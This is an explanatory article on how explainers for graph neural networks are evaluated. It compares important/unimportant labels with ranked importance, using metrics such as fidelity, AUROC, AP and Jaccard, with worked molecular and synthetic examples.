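# Scoring explanations of graph neural networks: important/unimportant labels or ranked importance

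## What a graph explanation is and what it can be checked against

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and banks use them to look for fraud in networks of transactions. It is hard to trace a GNN's prediction back to its input, so researchers have built explainers, which score the parts of an input graph by how much they mattered to a prediction. Researchers evaluate an explainer by comparing its scores with a reference. Most benchmarks use labels that mark each part as important or unimportant, while a smaller number of studies test whether the explainer ranks the parts in the right order.

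### From a molecule to a prediction

A molecule can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. For example, a ring of six carbon atoms bonded to the nitrogen of a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) has nine nodes and nine edges, leaving out the hydrogens. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which here encode the chemical element. Molecules of this sort appear in MUTAG, a dataset that sorts compounds by whether they cause mutations. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a MUTAG molecule that is mutagenic because of its nitro group.

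A GNN gets from the features to a prediction by message passing. Every node starts with a vector that holds its features, and in each round it combines that vector with messages from its neighbours. In the notation of Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, one round is

new h(v) = UPDATE( h(v), AGG{ MSG( h(v), h(u) ) : u is a neighbour of v } )

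Here h(v) is the vector of node v, MSG computes the message sent along each edge, AGG pools the incoming messages, and UPDATE combines the result with the node's old vector. After one round, the nitrogen's vector reflects both oxygens and the carbon next to it. After two rounds, that carbon's vector also reflects the oxygens, though it isn't bonded to them. The carbon on the far side of the ring is five bonds from either oxygen, so the oxygens affect its vector only from the fifth round on.

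*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares how three common architectures weight the messages. GIN adds the messages up, GCN scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends of the edge, and GATv2 learns attention weights that are normalised across each neighbourhood. In GCN and GATv2, the weight on a bond, and therefore the bond's contribution, depends on which other bonds are present.

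In node classification, the GNN predicts a node's label from that node's final vector, for instance whether an account in a payment network is fraudulent. Graph classification also needs a readout step, which pools the final vectors of all the nodes into one vector for the whole graph. Predicting "mutagenic" for the nine-atom molecule is an example of graph classification. GNNs also predict properties of edges, and numbers instead of classes, but most of the evaluation literature is about node and graph classification.

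### Sets, orders and amounts

For the molecule, an explainer might return nine importance scores, one per bond. It might instead score the atoms, or the individual features of each atom. A reader can interpret the scores as a set (these bonds mattered, the others did not), an order (this bond mattered more than that one), or amounts (this bond mattered twice as much as that one).

Reading scores as amounts is the most demanding interpretation, and only some explainers support it. Integrated Gradients, in the edge version that Di Mauro and colleagues use, produces scores that add up, apart from numerical error, to the change in the model's output between the graph with every edge switched off and the intact graph. An edge with a score of 0.6 therefore accounts for twice as much of that change as an edge with a score of 0.3. Many other explainers produce scores that don't add up this way. One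 can still rank these scores, and any rescaling that keeps larger scores larger preserves their order.

The table gives invented scores from two explainers for the same prediction.

| Bonds | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| First nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Second nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Carbon–nitrogen bond | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| The two ring bonds nearest the nitro group | 0.30 and 0.28 | 0.02 and 0.01 |
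| The four other ring bonds | 0.05 each | 0.49 each |

The usual way to turn scores into a set is to apply a cutoff. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain*, a widely used software module, offers three ways to do this. Its "hard" option sets every score below a chosen value to 0 and every other score to 1. With the value at 0.5, A and B return the same three bonds, those within the nitro group and the one joining it to the ring. The result no longer shows that A and B disagree about which of the three ranks first, or that B scored four ring bonds just below 0.5 while A scored them close to zero.

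The "topk" option leaves the k highest scores unchanged and sets the rest to 0, so it preserves the ranking only among the selected parts. "Topk_hard" also sets the kept scores to 1, so it shows only which parts were selected. With k = 2, A returns the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, whereas B returns the carbon–nitrogen bond and one nitrogen–oxygen bond, which scored 0.01 higher than the other nitrogen–oxygen bond. A top-k cut also fixes the size of the explanation in advance, so it returns k parts even when twice as many mattered or none stood out.

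With k = 4, B also has four bonds tied for the last place, so something other than importance must break the tie. Di Mauro and colleagues sort tied edges by their position in the data file and separately test random tie-breaking. They also had to decide what to rank, because a GNN treats an undirected bond as two directed edges, one each way, and an explainer may score the two differently. Ranking the edges separately doubles the length of the list, while adding their scores gives one entry per bond.

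An explainer can lose information even before its scores are divided into important and unimportant labels. Some parts of a graph count against a prediction, and an explainer that squares its gradients, as the early method Sensitivity Analysis does, gives such a part the same score as one that counts equally in favour. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) discusses GNNExplainer's inability to distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence. It derives a partial remedy for models with two classes, in which GNNExplainer is asked to explain the other class and keeps the negative evidence instead. Benchmark designers have to decide whether strong counter-evidence belongs near the top of a ranking or at the very bottom before they can mark an order right or wrong.

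### The main families of explainer

Gradient-based explainers score each part of the graph by how steeply the prediction changes as that part changes. Integrated Gradients adds up this slope along a path from a blank input to the real one. Mask-learning explainers give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and train this mask of weights to preserve the prediction while keeping the mask small. GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each prediction, while PGExplainer trains a small network that computes the probability of each edge.

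Shapley-based explainers borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A node's score is the average change in the prediction when that node joins each possible group of the other nodes, with every group size counting equally. The averaging is useful because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, two important nodes may affect the prediction only when both are missing. Deleting one node at a time would then give each a score of zero.

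Subgraph search looks directly for a good connected piece of the graph. SubgraphX, the best-known example, finds candidate pieces with Monte Carlo tree search and scores each piece as a whole using the Shapley value. It doesn't score the parts within a piece, so Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) had to leave it out when they compared explainers by how well their edge scores matched labels in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*.

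### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a GNN predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, and an explainer picks out the molecule's nitro group. We can check this explanation against chemistry, since nitro groups are known to cause mutations, or against the GNN, which may not have relied on the nitro group. Plausibility is agreement with whatever generated the data, and faithfulness is agreement with what the model used.

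Benchmarks for plausibility mostly rely on synthetic graphs. A generator attaches a small pattern, called a motif, to a random graph. The motif, typically a five-node "house", determines the class, and its parts are labelled as important. *GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced the method of that name, counted high scores on motif edges as accuracy, and by that measure the method beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) treats faithfulness and plausibility separately. Its own model is faithful by construction, because the contributions it reports add up exactly to its output. The paper measures plausibility with AUROC, the chance that a random important node outscores a random unimportant one. Integrated Gradients, applied to an ordinary GIN, reached 0.88 on one dataset and 0.22 on another. The score of 0.22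 is far worse than guessing, which could mean that the explainer misdescribed the GIN or that the GIN relied on something other than the labelled nodes.

A GNN can classify correctly without using the planted motif, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists ways this can happen. The GNN can predict class 0 by default and detect only the motif of class 1, in which case no explainer should find the motif of class 0. It can also recognise a motif from a fragment. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square and the triangle inside the house motif led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. Yuan and colleagues therefore call planted motifs reasonable approximations of the truth, and hold that explanations should identify what the model relies on rather than what people consider important. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues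 (2026) go further in *Measuring What Matters* and build a benchmark without labels.

An explanation can legitimately aim to describe the model, as an auditor would want, or the phenomenon the model predicts, as a chemist hoping to learn about mutagenicity would want. PyTorch Geometric makes users choose between the two. But a plausibility score is evidence about an explainer only to the extent that the GNN learned the rule behind the labels, and good test accuracy does not establish that it did.

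### Fidelity

The commonest measure of faithfulness is fidelity: how much the prediction changes when one removes the explanation from the graph, or keeps the explanation alone. Yuan and colleagues define the two versions as

Fidelity+ = average over graphs of [ p(whole graph) − p(graph without the explanation) ]

Fidelity− = average over graphs of [ p(whole graph) − p(explanation alone) ]

where p is the probability that the GNN assigns to the class it originally predicted. Suppose the GNN gives the molecule a 0.95 chance of being mutagenic, 0.20 without the nitro group, and 0.93 for the nitro group by itself. Fidelity+ is then 0.75 and Fidelity− is 0.02. High values are good for Fidelity+, which tests whether the explanation was necessary, and low values are good for Fidelity−, which tests whether it was sufficient. (Kakkad and colleagues use the bare word "fidelity" for a version of the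 second, so a low "fidelity" in one paper can be a success and in another a failure.)

An explanation can score well on Fidelity− and badly on Fidelity+. Yuan and colleagues ran PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, with explanations limited to 30% of the graph. Its Fidelity− was 0.023, the best of any method they tested, so the selected parts were enough to preserve the prediction. But its Fidelity+ was 0.113, against 0.490 for a random selection of the same size, so deleting the selected parts affected the prediction less than deleting parts at random. The GNN may have relied on other evidence that remained in the graph, or random deletions may have left graphs so unlike the training data that the output meant little. We can't tell which from these two scores alone.

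An explanation's size also affects its fidelity, because removing more of a graph usually changes the prediction more. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, the share of the graph left out of the explanation. This form of fidelity is computed from a list of 0s and 1s, so continuous scores must first be converted with a cutoff. Two explainers that select the same set then get the same fidelity, even if they rank its parts differently. Testing the ranking requires removing parts repeatedly, from the highest score to the lowest.

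### Ranking parts and ranking explainers

In this literature, "ranking" can mean the order of the parts within a single graph, such as the nine bonds of the molecule, or the order of explainers by performance. Here it means the first. Nerini and colleagues produce both kinds of ranking. One of their metrics tests whether an explainer's order of edges or features beats random orders, and they then use the results to compare eight explainers.

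Statistics for comparing orders, such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, are used in both settings, so they are easy to misread. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports high values of both when it correlates the performance of explanation methods under two evaluation metrics, one that needs labels and one that does not. This supports using the label-free metric to choose between methods, but it does not show whether any of those methods put the edges of a graph in the right order.

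There are three positions on what an evaluation should check. The first is that labels are enough, because a good explanation separates the parts of the graph that mattered from those that did not. Benchmarks such as GraphXAI, described in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), supply reference explanations for testing this. The second position is that order matters, because people read the top of a list first and an explainer can find the right parts but misjudge which of them counted most. The third is that some explanations have no order, because the model used several parts jointly or interchangeably, and any ranking among them would be an artefact of the method.

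## The case for important/unimportant labels

A benchmark can check an explainer only against what its designers know. When they attach a house motif to a random graph and let the motif determine the class, they know that the house matters but rarely whether its roof matters more than its base, because the construction doesn't establish this. Supporters of labels conclude that a benchmark should test whether an explainer found the house, not how it ranked the parts.

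### From binding rules to planted motifs

An early version of this approach comes from drug discovery. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, wanted to know whether networks that predict which molecules bind to a protein had learned the mechanism of binding. To check this against a known mechanism, they made up 16 binding rules, such as "phenyl" or "naphthalene and no primary amine", and used them to label molecules from the ZINC database as binding or non-binding. They trained two kinds of GNN on each rule and scored the atoms of the test molecules with Integrated Gradients.

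They then introduced the attribution-AUC. Every atom in a required fragment gets the label 1, every other atom gets 0, and the metric is the AUROC of the atom scores against these labels, averaged over the test molecules. In one molecule that satisfied the phenyl rule, the six ring atoms scored 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the highest-scoring atom outside the ring scored 0.03. The attribution-AUC for this molecule is 1.0 because every ring atom outscored every atom outside the ring, and the differences among the six ring atoms don't affect it.

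If a rule requires a fragment to be absent, McCloskey and colleagues first multiply the scores by −1, so that atoms that count strongly against binding rank highest. If a rule offers alternatives, or a molecule contains several copies of a fragment, they try each acceptable labelling and keep the best result.

*GNNExplainer* (2019) applied the same idea to edges and synthetic graphs. It treats explanation as binary classification, with the motif's edges as the positive class and the importance scores as the classifier's output. Its best-known dataset, BA-Shapes, is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 house-shaped motifs attached and random edges added as noise. The GNN predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one. Two more datasets attach six-node cycles or three-by-three grids to a binary tree. The explainer beat the alternatives by up to 43.0% on the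 grids, the hardest dataset.

According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, PGExplainer (2020) kept this way of scoring, and the "accuracy" in both papers is AUROC. The ZORRO paper instead used "accuracy" for the rate at which selected edges match the labelled ones, and the CF-GNNExplainer paper used it for the proportion of explanations that are correct.

### How a benchmark gets its labels

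*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* describes GraphXAI, a library that includes a generator called ShapeGGen. ShapeGGen produces a graph and its labels together, and it generates the library's basic dataset, SG-Base.

1. It makes 1,200 small subgraphs. Each starts as a five-node house and gains about six more nodes, which attach preferentially to the well-connected nodes of the house.
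2. It joins the subgraphs with random edges and rejects any edge that would put more than two houses in a node's immediate neighbourhood.
3. It assigns each node to class 0 if there is one house in that neighbourhood and to class 1 if there are two.
4. It gives each node a list of features, four of which correlate with the class. The rest are random.
5. For each node, it writes three lists of labels covering everything within three edges, which is as far as a three-layer GNN can see. A nearby node gets a 1 if it belongs to a house, a feature gets a 1 if it is among the informative four, and an edge gets a 1 if both its ends lie in houses.

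Even here the labels involve choices. Under the formula for edge labels, an important edge can also have the explained node as one of its ends, but under the paper's pseudocode it can't. The class depends only on houses in the immediate neighbourhood, but the labels are defined to cover houses up to three edges away, so a GNN that had learned the rule perfectly could ignore some of the nodes marked important.

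In chemical tasks, the labels come from a known substructure. GraphXAI's Benzene dataset has 12,000 molecules, and the GNN must predict whether each contains a benzene ring. In the nine-atom molecule from the previous section, the six carbons are labeled 1, and the nitrogen and two oxygens are labeled 0. If a molecule has several benzene rings, each ring counts as a correct explanation, and the explainer is scored against the one it matches best.

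GraphXAI's version of MUTAG uses chemical groups known to cause mutations, including the nitro group. The original dataset has 4,337 molecules, but this version includes only the 1,768 whose class corresponds directly to the presence or absence of five such groups.

Choosing these substructures requires a chemist, so few real-world datasets have labels. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues automate the choice in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (2025), using Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, a classic procedure for telling graphs apart. Every atom starts with a colour for its element. Each round updates an atom's colour using its neighbours' colours, so after three rounds two atoms share a colour only if the procedure can't distinguish their surroundings out to three bonds.

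The method then looks for a colour much more common in one class than in the other. It discards the molecules that break the pattern, so that in the remaining dataset the colour occurs in every molecule of one class and none of the other. For a colour from the third round, the important atoms are those within three bonds of an atom of that colour. A variant finds one colour for each class. Fontanesi and colleagues publish 15 such datasets, with between 901 and 5,872 molecules each, and provide code to generate over 2,000 more.

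Message-passing GNNs can distinguish at most what this colouring distinguishes, and some architectures reach that limit in theory. A suitable GNN can therefore learn every pattern the method labels, whereas it may be unable to learn a motif chosen by hand. However, the method works only with discrete node features and finds at most one pattern per class, and the patterns may mean nothing to a chemist.

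### The metrics

Suppose an explainer has selected some parts of a graph, either directly or through a cutoff. True positives (TP) are the important parts it selected, false positives (FP) are the unimportant parts it selected, and false negatives (FN) are the important parts it missed. Four common metrics use these counts:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

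Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For a single graph, F1 and Jaccard always rank two selections in the same order, because F1 = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score.

Two further metrics use the scores directly and need no cutoff. Let P be the number of important parts, N the number of unimportant ones and s(i) the score of part i. Then

AUROC = (1 / (P·N)) · Σ 1[ s(i) > s(j) ], summed over every important i and unimportant j

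AP = (1 / P) · Σ (precision among the parts ranked at or above i), summed over every important i

AUROC is the share of important–unimportant pairs that the explainer ranks correctly, with ties usually counting as half. AP is a common way to estimate PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

The two invented explainers from the previous section show how the metrics can differ. Suppose the labels mark only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds as important. Explainer A ranks these two bonds first, while Explainer B ranks them second and third, after the carbon–nitrogen bond.

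| Metric | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, cutoff 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Recall, cutoff 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1, cutoff 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard, cutoff 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard, top 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AP | 1.00 | 0.58 |

With the cutoff, both explainers select the same three bonds and get the same results. B's single mistake lowers its AUROC by 0.14 and its AP by 0.42, because AP weights errors at the top of the list far more heavily than AUROC does.

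AUROC and PR-AUC differ more when unimportant parts far outnumber important ones, as they do in most graphs. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that GNNExplainer had an AUROC of 0.98 but a PR-AUC of 0.51 on BA-Shapes, for nodes in the middle of a house motif. AUROC depends on the false positive rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of unimportant edges. A few wrong edges hardly change that rate, even if they make up half of the explanation.

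The choice of cutoff can matter just as much. The function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.basic* offers accuracy, recall, precision, F1 and AUROC, with a default cutoff of 0.5. This suits masks whose weights run from 0 to 1, but the highest atom score in the phenyl example was 0.29, so at 0.5 an explanation with a perfect AUROC would have zero recall. The function also applies the cutoff to the reference for every metric, which turns a graded reference into binary labels.

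### Why stop at labels

The phenyl example also illustrates the best argument for labels. A molecule satisfies the rule only if all six ring atoms are in place, so the rule gives no reason to rank one ring atom above another. Integrated Gradients nevertheless gave some of them four times the score of others. A benchmark that ranked the ring atoms would have to use an arbitrary order, and would penalise explainers for not reproducing it. Labels avoid this problem because they only separate the ring from the rest of the molecule.

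Labels also allow comparisons between explainers with different kinds of output. SubgraphX returns a subgraph without scoring the parts inside it, so its output contains little that a ranking metric can score. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* still compared it with seven other explainers by taking the top 25% of nodes from each and computing the Jaccard score. On SG-Base, SubgraphX came first with 0.324, followed by GradCAM, a gradient-based method, with 0.222. A random selection scored 0.148, better than Integrated Gradients (0.142) and GNNExplainer (0.102).

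These values are hard to interpret without the random baseline. Unless exactly a quarter of the nodes are important, even a flawless explainer can't reach 1 under this protocol. But the limit is the same for all the methods, and the comparison shows that two widely used explainers did no better than chance at finding houses.

People are usually shown an explanation as a highlighted subgraph, and someone has to choose a cutoff to produce it. An explainer may rank edges well and still give the user a poor subgraph, so *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* recommends reporting metrics that depend on the cutoff alongside PR-AUC.

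Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, present a type of GNN whose predictions break down exactly into contributions from each node and feature. They solve the cutoff problem by treating the top k nodes as important, where k is the number of nodes in the labelled motif. Their main metric is the Jaccard score between these nodes and the motif. They prefer it to AUROC because AUROC can be high even when the top k nodes differ from the motif.

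In a 25-node graph with a five-node motif, suppose an explainer ranks one irrelevant node first and the five motif nodes next. It ranks the motif node higher in 95 of the 100 pairs of one motif node and one irrelevant node, so its AUROC is 0.95. Its top five contain only four motif nodes, so its Jaccard score is 4/6, or 0.67. Both metrics reach 1 only when all the motif nodes come first, but they penalize errors by different amounts.

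The paper's results show the difference. On BA-2Motifs, Integrated Gradients had an AUROC of 0.89 and a Jaccard score of 0.54, the Jaccard score expected of an explainer that typically finds three or four of the five motif nodes. GNNExplainer had a lower AUROC, 0.82, and a slightly higher Jaccard score, 0.57, but Jaccard scores varied so much between training runs that its lead on that metric means little. The B-cos model had an AUROC of 0.96 and a Jaccard score of 0.84.

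*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* had already pointed out in 2021 that setting k to the size of the motif gives the explainer part of the answer. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows that size. For nodes at the top of a house, GNNExplainer recovered 65% of the labelled edges when it could keep only six edges and 98% when it could keep 20. Jaccard at the right k compares explainers fairly, because they all get the same information, but it doesn't test whether an explainer can determine how large its explanation should be.

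### When the model ignores the motif

All of this assumes that the GNN uses the parts marked important. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* draws on Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) for three ways a comparison with labels can go wrong. A graph may contain several patterns that each reveal the class, and the GNN may have learned only one of them. The GNN may also be a weak predictor that relies on something else. In both cases, an explainer that describes the GNN correctly gets a low score. The third problem is that the labels may be so easy to match that a trivial baseline succeeds.

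There is evidence that this happens with the standard motifs. As the previous section mentioned, fragments of the house can be enough for a correct prediction. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* also measured the GNN's uncertainty, as entropy, given only part of the graph. For nodes in the middle of a house, the entropy was 0.96 with the house alone and 0.93 with everything within the GNN's reach. If the house were the whole explanation, the extra nodes and edges should not have lowered the entropy. Fontanesi and colleagues cite a study in which different GNN architectures, all trained to perfect accuracy, relied on equally valid explanations that differed from the official one.

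One response is to design better datasets. ShapeGGen's designers built it to avoid all three problems, and they say its explanations are unique. But some of the features it generates correlate with the class, so a GNN could rely on those features and make little use of the houses. The node and edge labels would then be wrong for that GNN, however carefully the motifs were placed. The automatically built datasets have a similar problem, because a GNN that can learn the whole labelled pattern may still use only part of it.

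Another response is to choose the labels after training. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes testing several candidate motifs on the GNN and labelling as important the one that gives the right prediction with the least uncertainty. This ties the labels to the model, but it also makes them depend on how the GNN behaves on isolated fragments, which may look nothing like its training data.

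McCloskey and colleagues' GNNs classified molecules almost perfectly, yet for the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl" the attribution-AUC was only 0.70 for one type of GNN and 0.60 for the other. Either Integrated Gradients had misdescribed the networks or the networks had not learned the rule. To find out which, the researchers edited molecules where the scores were wrong. In one case they inserted a carbon atom between the amine and some wrongly highlighted ring atoms. The edited molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20.

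They found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution-AUC, and concluded that the networks had failed to learn those rules. This is a good reason to keep labels, since the low scores revealed a fault that test accuracy had not revealed. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to rank explainers, because the networks caused the low scores, and the edits don't show how accurately Integrated Gradients described what the networks were doing instead. Two of the affected rules, "fluoride and carbonyl" and "unbranched alkane and carbonyl", closely match tasks that GraphXAI now uses to compare explainers.

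### A model whose reasoning is known

The most direct answer is to build the GNN by hand. In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (2025), Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson constructed a white-box model that imitates label propagation, a simple method in which each node adopts the majority class of its neighbours. Because they chose the weights themselves, they could prove which edges the model uses. Their benchmark uses labels, and one of them was later first author of the label-free benchmark of 2026.

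A node starts as (1, 0) if it belongs to the first class, (0, 1) if it belongs to the second and (0, 0) if its class is unknown. Suppose a node has *a* neighbours in the first class and *b* in the second. The model adds their vectors to get (*a*, *b*), and its weight matrix turns this into (*a* − *b*, *b* − *a*). It then sets the negative entry to zero, leaving only the majority's lead. After the last round, the model subtracts the second entry from the first and applies a sigmoid function to get the probability of the first class. With three neighbours in the first class and one in the second, the lead is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. Models with more than one round rescale the vectors to length 1 between rounds, so each neighbour counts once, however large its own majority was.

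Nerini and colleagues define an important subgraph as a set of edges that meets two conditions:

1. Removing the set brings the probability of the predicted class down to 0.5 or below.
2. Removing any smaller part of the set does not.

In the example, removing one of the three supporting edges leaves a majority of two to one, so the prediction stands. Removing two produces a tie. Each pair of supporting edges is therefore an important subgraph, and the union of these pairs contains all three edges. The opposing edge belongs to no minimal set, because removing it only strengthens the prediction. The definition thus identifies important edges even when they are redundant. A test that deleted one edge at a time would miss them, because no single deletion changes the predicted class.

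The benchmark is based on one axiom. If S is the union of all important subgraphs and β(e) is the explainer's score for edge e, then |β(e)| > |β(e′)| for every edge e in S and every edge e′ outside it. The axiom requires scores to separate important edges from unimportant ones, but it doesn't require any order within either group. For a two-round model, the paper proves that, as intuition suggests, S includes the edges to the target from neighbours that adopted the predicted class, and the edges to those neighbours from nodes that started in that class.

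The absolute values in the axiom cause a problem with counter-evidence. In the one-round example, Integrated Gradients gives each supporting edge a score of about 0.19 and the opposing edge −0.19. The signed scores separate the supporting edges from the opposing one, but their absolute values are equal, so Integrated Gradients violates the axiom as written.

The experiments used random graphs of 1,000 nodes at three densities and three citation networks, Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv. In each graph, 80% of the nodes started with a known class. The researchers compared GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and two methods that trace the output back through the network, LRP and Deconvolution. They also tried SubgraphX but left it out of the comparison because it was slow and its results were worse. SubgraphX picks nodes and returns all the edges between them, which is a poor fit for labels on single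 edges. Labels make it possible to score SubgraphX, but the result depends on whether the labels are on nodes or edges.

No explainer separated important from unimportant edges correctly in every case. On the random graphs, every explainer's false positive rate stayed near zero at cutoffs above zero, while precision varied much more with the cutoff. Nerini and colleagues conclude that PR-AUC is the more sensitive measure when important edges are rare. The table gives the mean PR-AUC, as a percentage, on the citation networks before and after the first of two corrections.

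| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 → 99.5 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 95.3 → 95.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.5 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 92.1 → 96.9 |
| Deconvolution | 91.3 → 99.7 | 95.3 → 98.7 | 65.7 → 96.2 |
| LRP | 99.4 → 100.0 | 98.9 → 100.0 | 97.5 → 99.2 |

The first correction deals with a recurring error in which an explainer marks the edge from a distant node to one of the target's neighbours as important, but marks the edge from that neighbour to the target as unimportant. A message that takes this route has to cross the second edge, so the correction lowers the score of the first. An edge counts as unimportant if its score is below 0 for methods with signed scores, or below 0.5 for GNNExplainer. Deconvolution gained most, rising 30 points on OGBN-ArXiv. Some of the gain is built in, however, because the rule follows from the same analysis of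 the model that produced the labels.

The second correction concerns dense graphs, where LRP and Deconvolution gave most edges scores very close to zero and numerical errors blurred the differences. Multiplying the model's weights by a constant below 1 spreads the scores out without changing any predicted class. With both corrections, Deconvolution and LRP performed about as well as Integrated Gradients. The rescaling relies on a property of the hand-built model, and shrinking the weights of an ordinary trained GNN might change its predictions.

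The white-box model answers the objection for one GNN, which cannot have ignored the labelled edges because their importance follows from its weights. The results may not carry over to trained GNNs, since the model follows a single simple heuristic and weights all messages equally, unlike GNNs with attention. Nerini and colleagues leave other heuristics, attention and graph-level tasks to future work. On Cora and PubMed, every explainer scores above 98 after the first correction, which makes good methods hard to tell apart.

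The labels are also coarser than the reasoning behind them. In the two-round model, an edge from a neighbour to the target carries that neighbour's whole vote. If five nodes with the predicted class connect to the neighbour and no opposing nodes do, deleting one of their edges doesn't change its vote, yet all six edges are labelled 1.

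## What important/unimportant labels leave unmeasured

On the white-box benchmark, an explainer could rank those five edges above the one that carries the neighbour's whole vote and still get a perfect score. People who want benchmarks to check how edges are ranked object to this. A small invented example shows how misleading the scores can be.

### Eight edges and three explainers

Suppose a graph has eight edges, and we know how much each contributes to a GNN's prediction. Edge a contributes 50% of the total, b 30%, c 15% and d 5%. Edges e, f, g and h contribute nothing. A benchmark with binary labels marks a, b, c and d as important and the other four as unimportant.

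Three explainers rank the edges from most to least important:

- P: a b c d e f g h
- Q: d c b a e f g h
- R: a b c e d f g h

P is correct. Q finds the four important edges but puts them in reverse order. R's only mistake is placing an irrelevant edge just above d.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 |
| AP | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Precision among the top four | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Share of the importance in the top two | 80% | 20% | 80% |

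Q scores perfectly on all three label-based metrics, and R scores lower. But for someone who looks only at the top two edges, R shows 80% of what drove the prediction and Q shows 20%.

Scores based on these labels also don't reflect how serious a mistake is. A fourth explainer, S, ranks the edges b c d e a f g h. R ranked the 5% edge below an irrelevant one, but S does this to edge a, which accounts for half of the prediction. S's top four edges carry only 50% of the importance, compared with 95% for R's, yet both explainers get the same AUROC, AP and precision.

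Replacing each edge in a ranking with its label turns P and Q into the same sequence, 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, and R and S into 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. Any metric computed from these labels alone gives P and Q the same score, and likewise R and S. Precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard at any top-k cutoff are all computed this way, so switching between them doesn't help distinguish the rankings in either pair.

### The pairs that AUROC leaves out

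We can count exactly what AUROC leaves unmeasured. The previous section defined it as the share of important–unimportant pairs that an explainer ranks correctly. According to *Variance of the area under the nonparametric ROC curve*, Bamber showed in 1975 that the area under the ROC curve, computed with the trapezoidal rule, equals the Mann–Whitney U-statistic, which here is the number of correctly ranked pairs divided by the total number of pairs.

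If m of a graph's n parts are important, the n(n−1)/2 possible pairs fall into three groups:

- m(n−m) pairs with one important and one unimportant part
- m(m−1)/2 pairs of important parts
- (n−m)(n−m−1)/2 pairs of unimportant parts

In the example, 16 of the 28 pairs are mixed, 6 contain two important edges, and 6 contain two unimportant edges. AUROC depends only on the mixed pairs. Reordering the important edges among themselves, or the unimportant edges among themselves, doesn't change the sequence of 1s and 0s, so the number of mixed pairs in the right order stays the same.

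Leaving out the six pairs of unimportant edges loses no information here, because none of those edges contributed. The six pairs of important edges do have a correct order, and Q ranks all six pairs wrongly. All 24 orderings of the four important edges give an AUROC of 1 as long as those edges come first, but the share of the importance in the top two edges ranges from 20% to 80%.

In larger graphs, pairs of important parts are a small fraction of all pairs. A 25-node graph with a five-node motif has 300 pairs of nodes, of which 100 are mixed, 190 are between unimportant nodes and 10 are between motif nodes. But a good explainer ranks the motif nodes highest, so the order within those 10 pairs determines which nodes a reader sees first.

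Q's advantage over R also depends on the benchmark's cutoff between important and unimportant. The table shows the AUROC of Q and R at four possible cutoffs.

| Edges labelled important | Mixed pairs | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| a, b, c | 15 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| a, b | 12 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| a | 7 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Q wins only if d, with its 5%, gets the same label as a. Labelling only the strongest edges as important would avoid this, but the score would then depend on fewer pairs. One misplaced edge changes AUROC by 0.14 when only a is labelled, compared with 0.06 when all four are. The benchmark would also give no credit for finding b, which accounts for 30% of the prediction. Scoring the explainers at all four cutoffs between important and unimportant would avoid both problems, but a designer who knows where to put all four already knows the order of the edges.

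### Does AUROC already measure ranking?

AUROC is a ranking metric because it depends only on the order of an explainer's scores. With important/unimportant labels, it tests whether that order puts the important group above the unimportant one. It doesn't test the order within either group, because the labels don't rank the items in a group.

AUROC ignores the order of items that share a label. This is right for the ring atoms in the phenyl example, because the rule gives no reason to rank them. But edges a and d also share a label, even though a contributed ten times as much as d, so AUROC does not penalize an explanation that wrongly ranks d above a.

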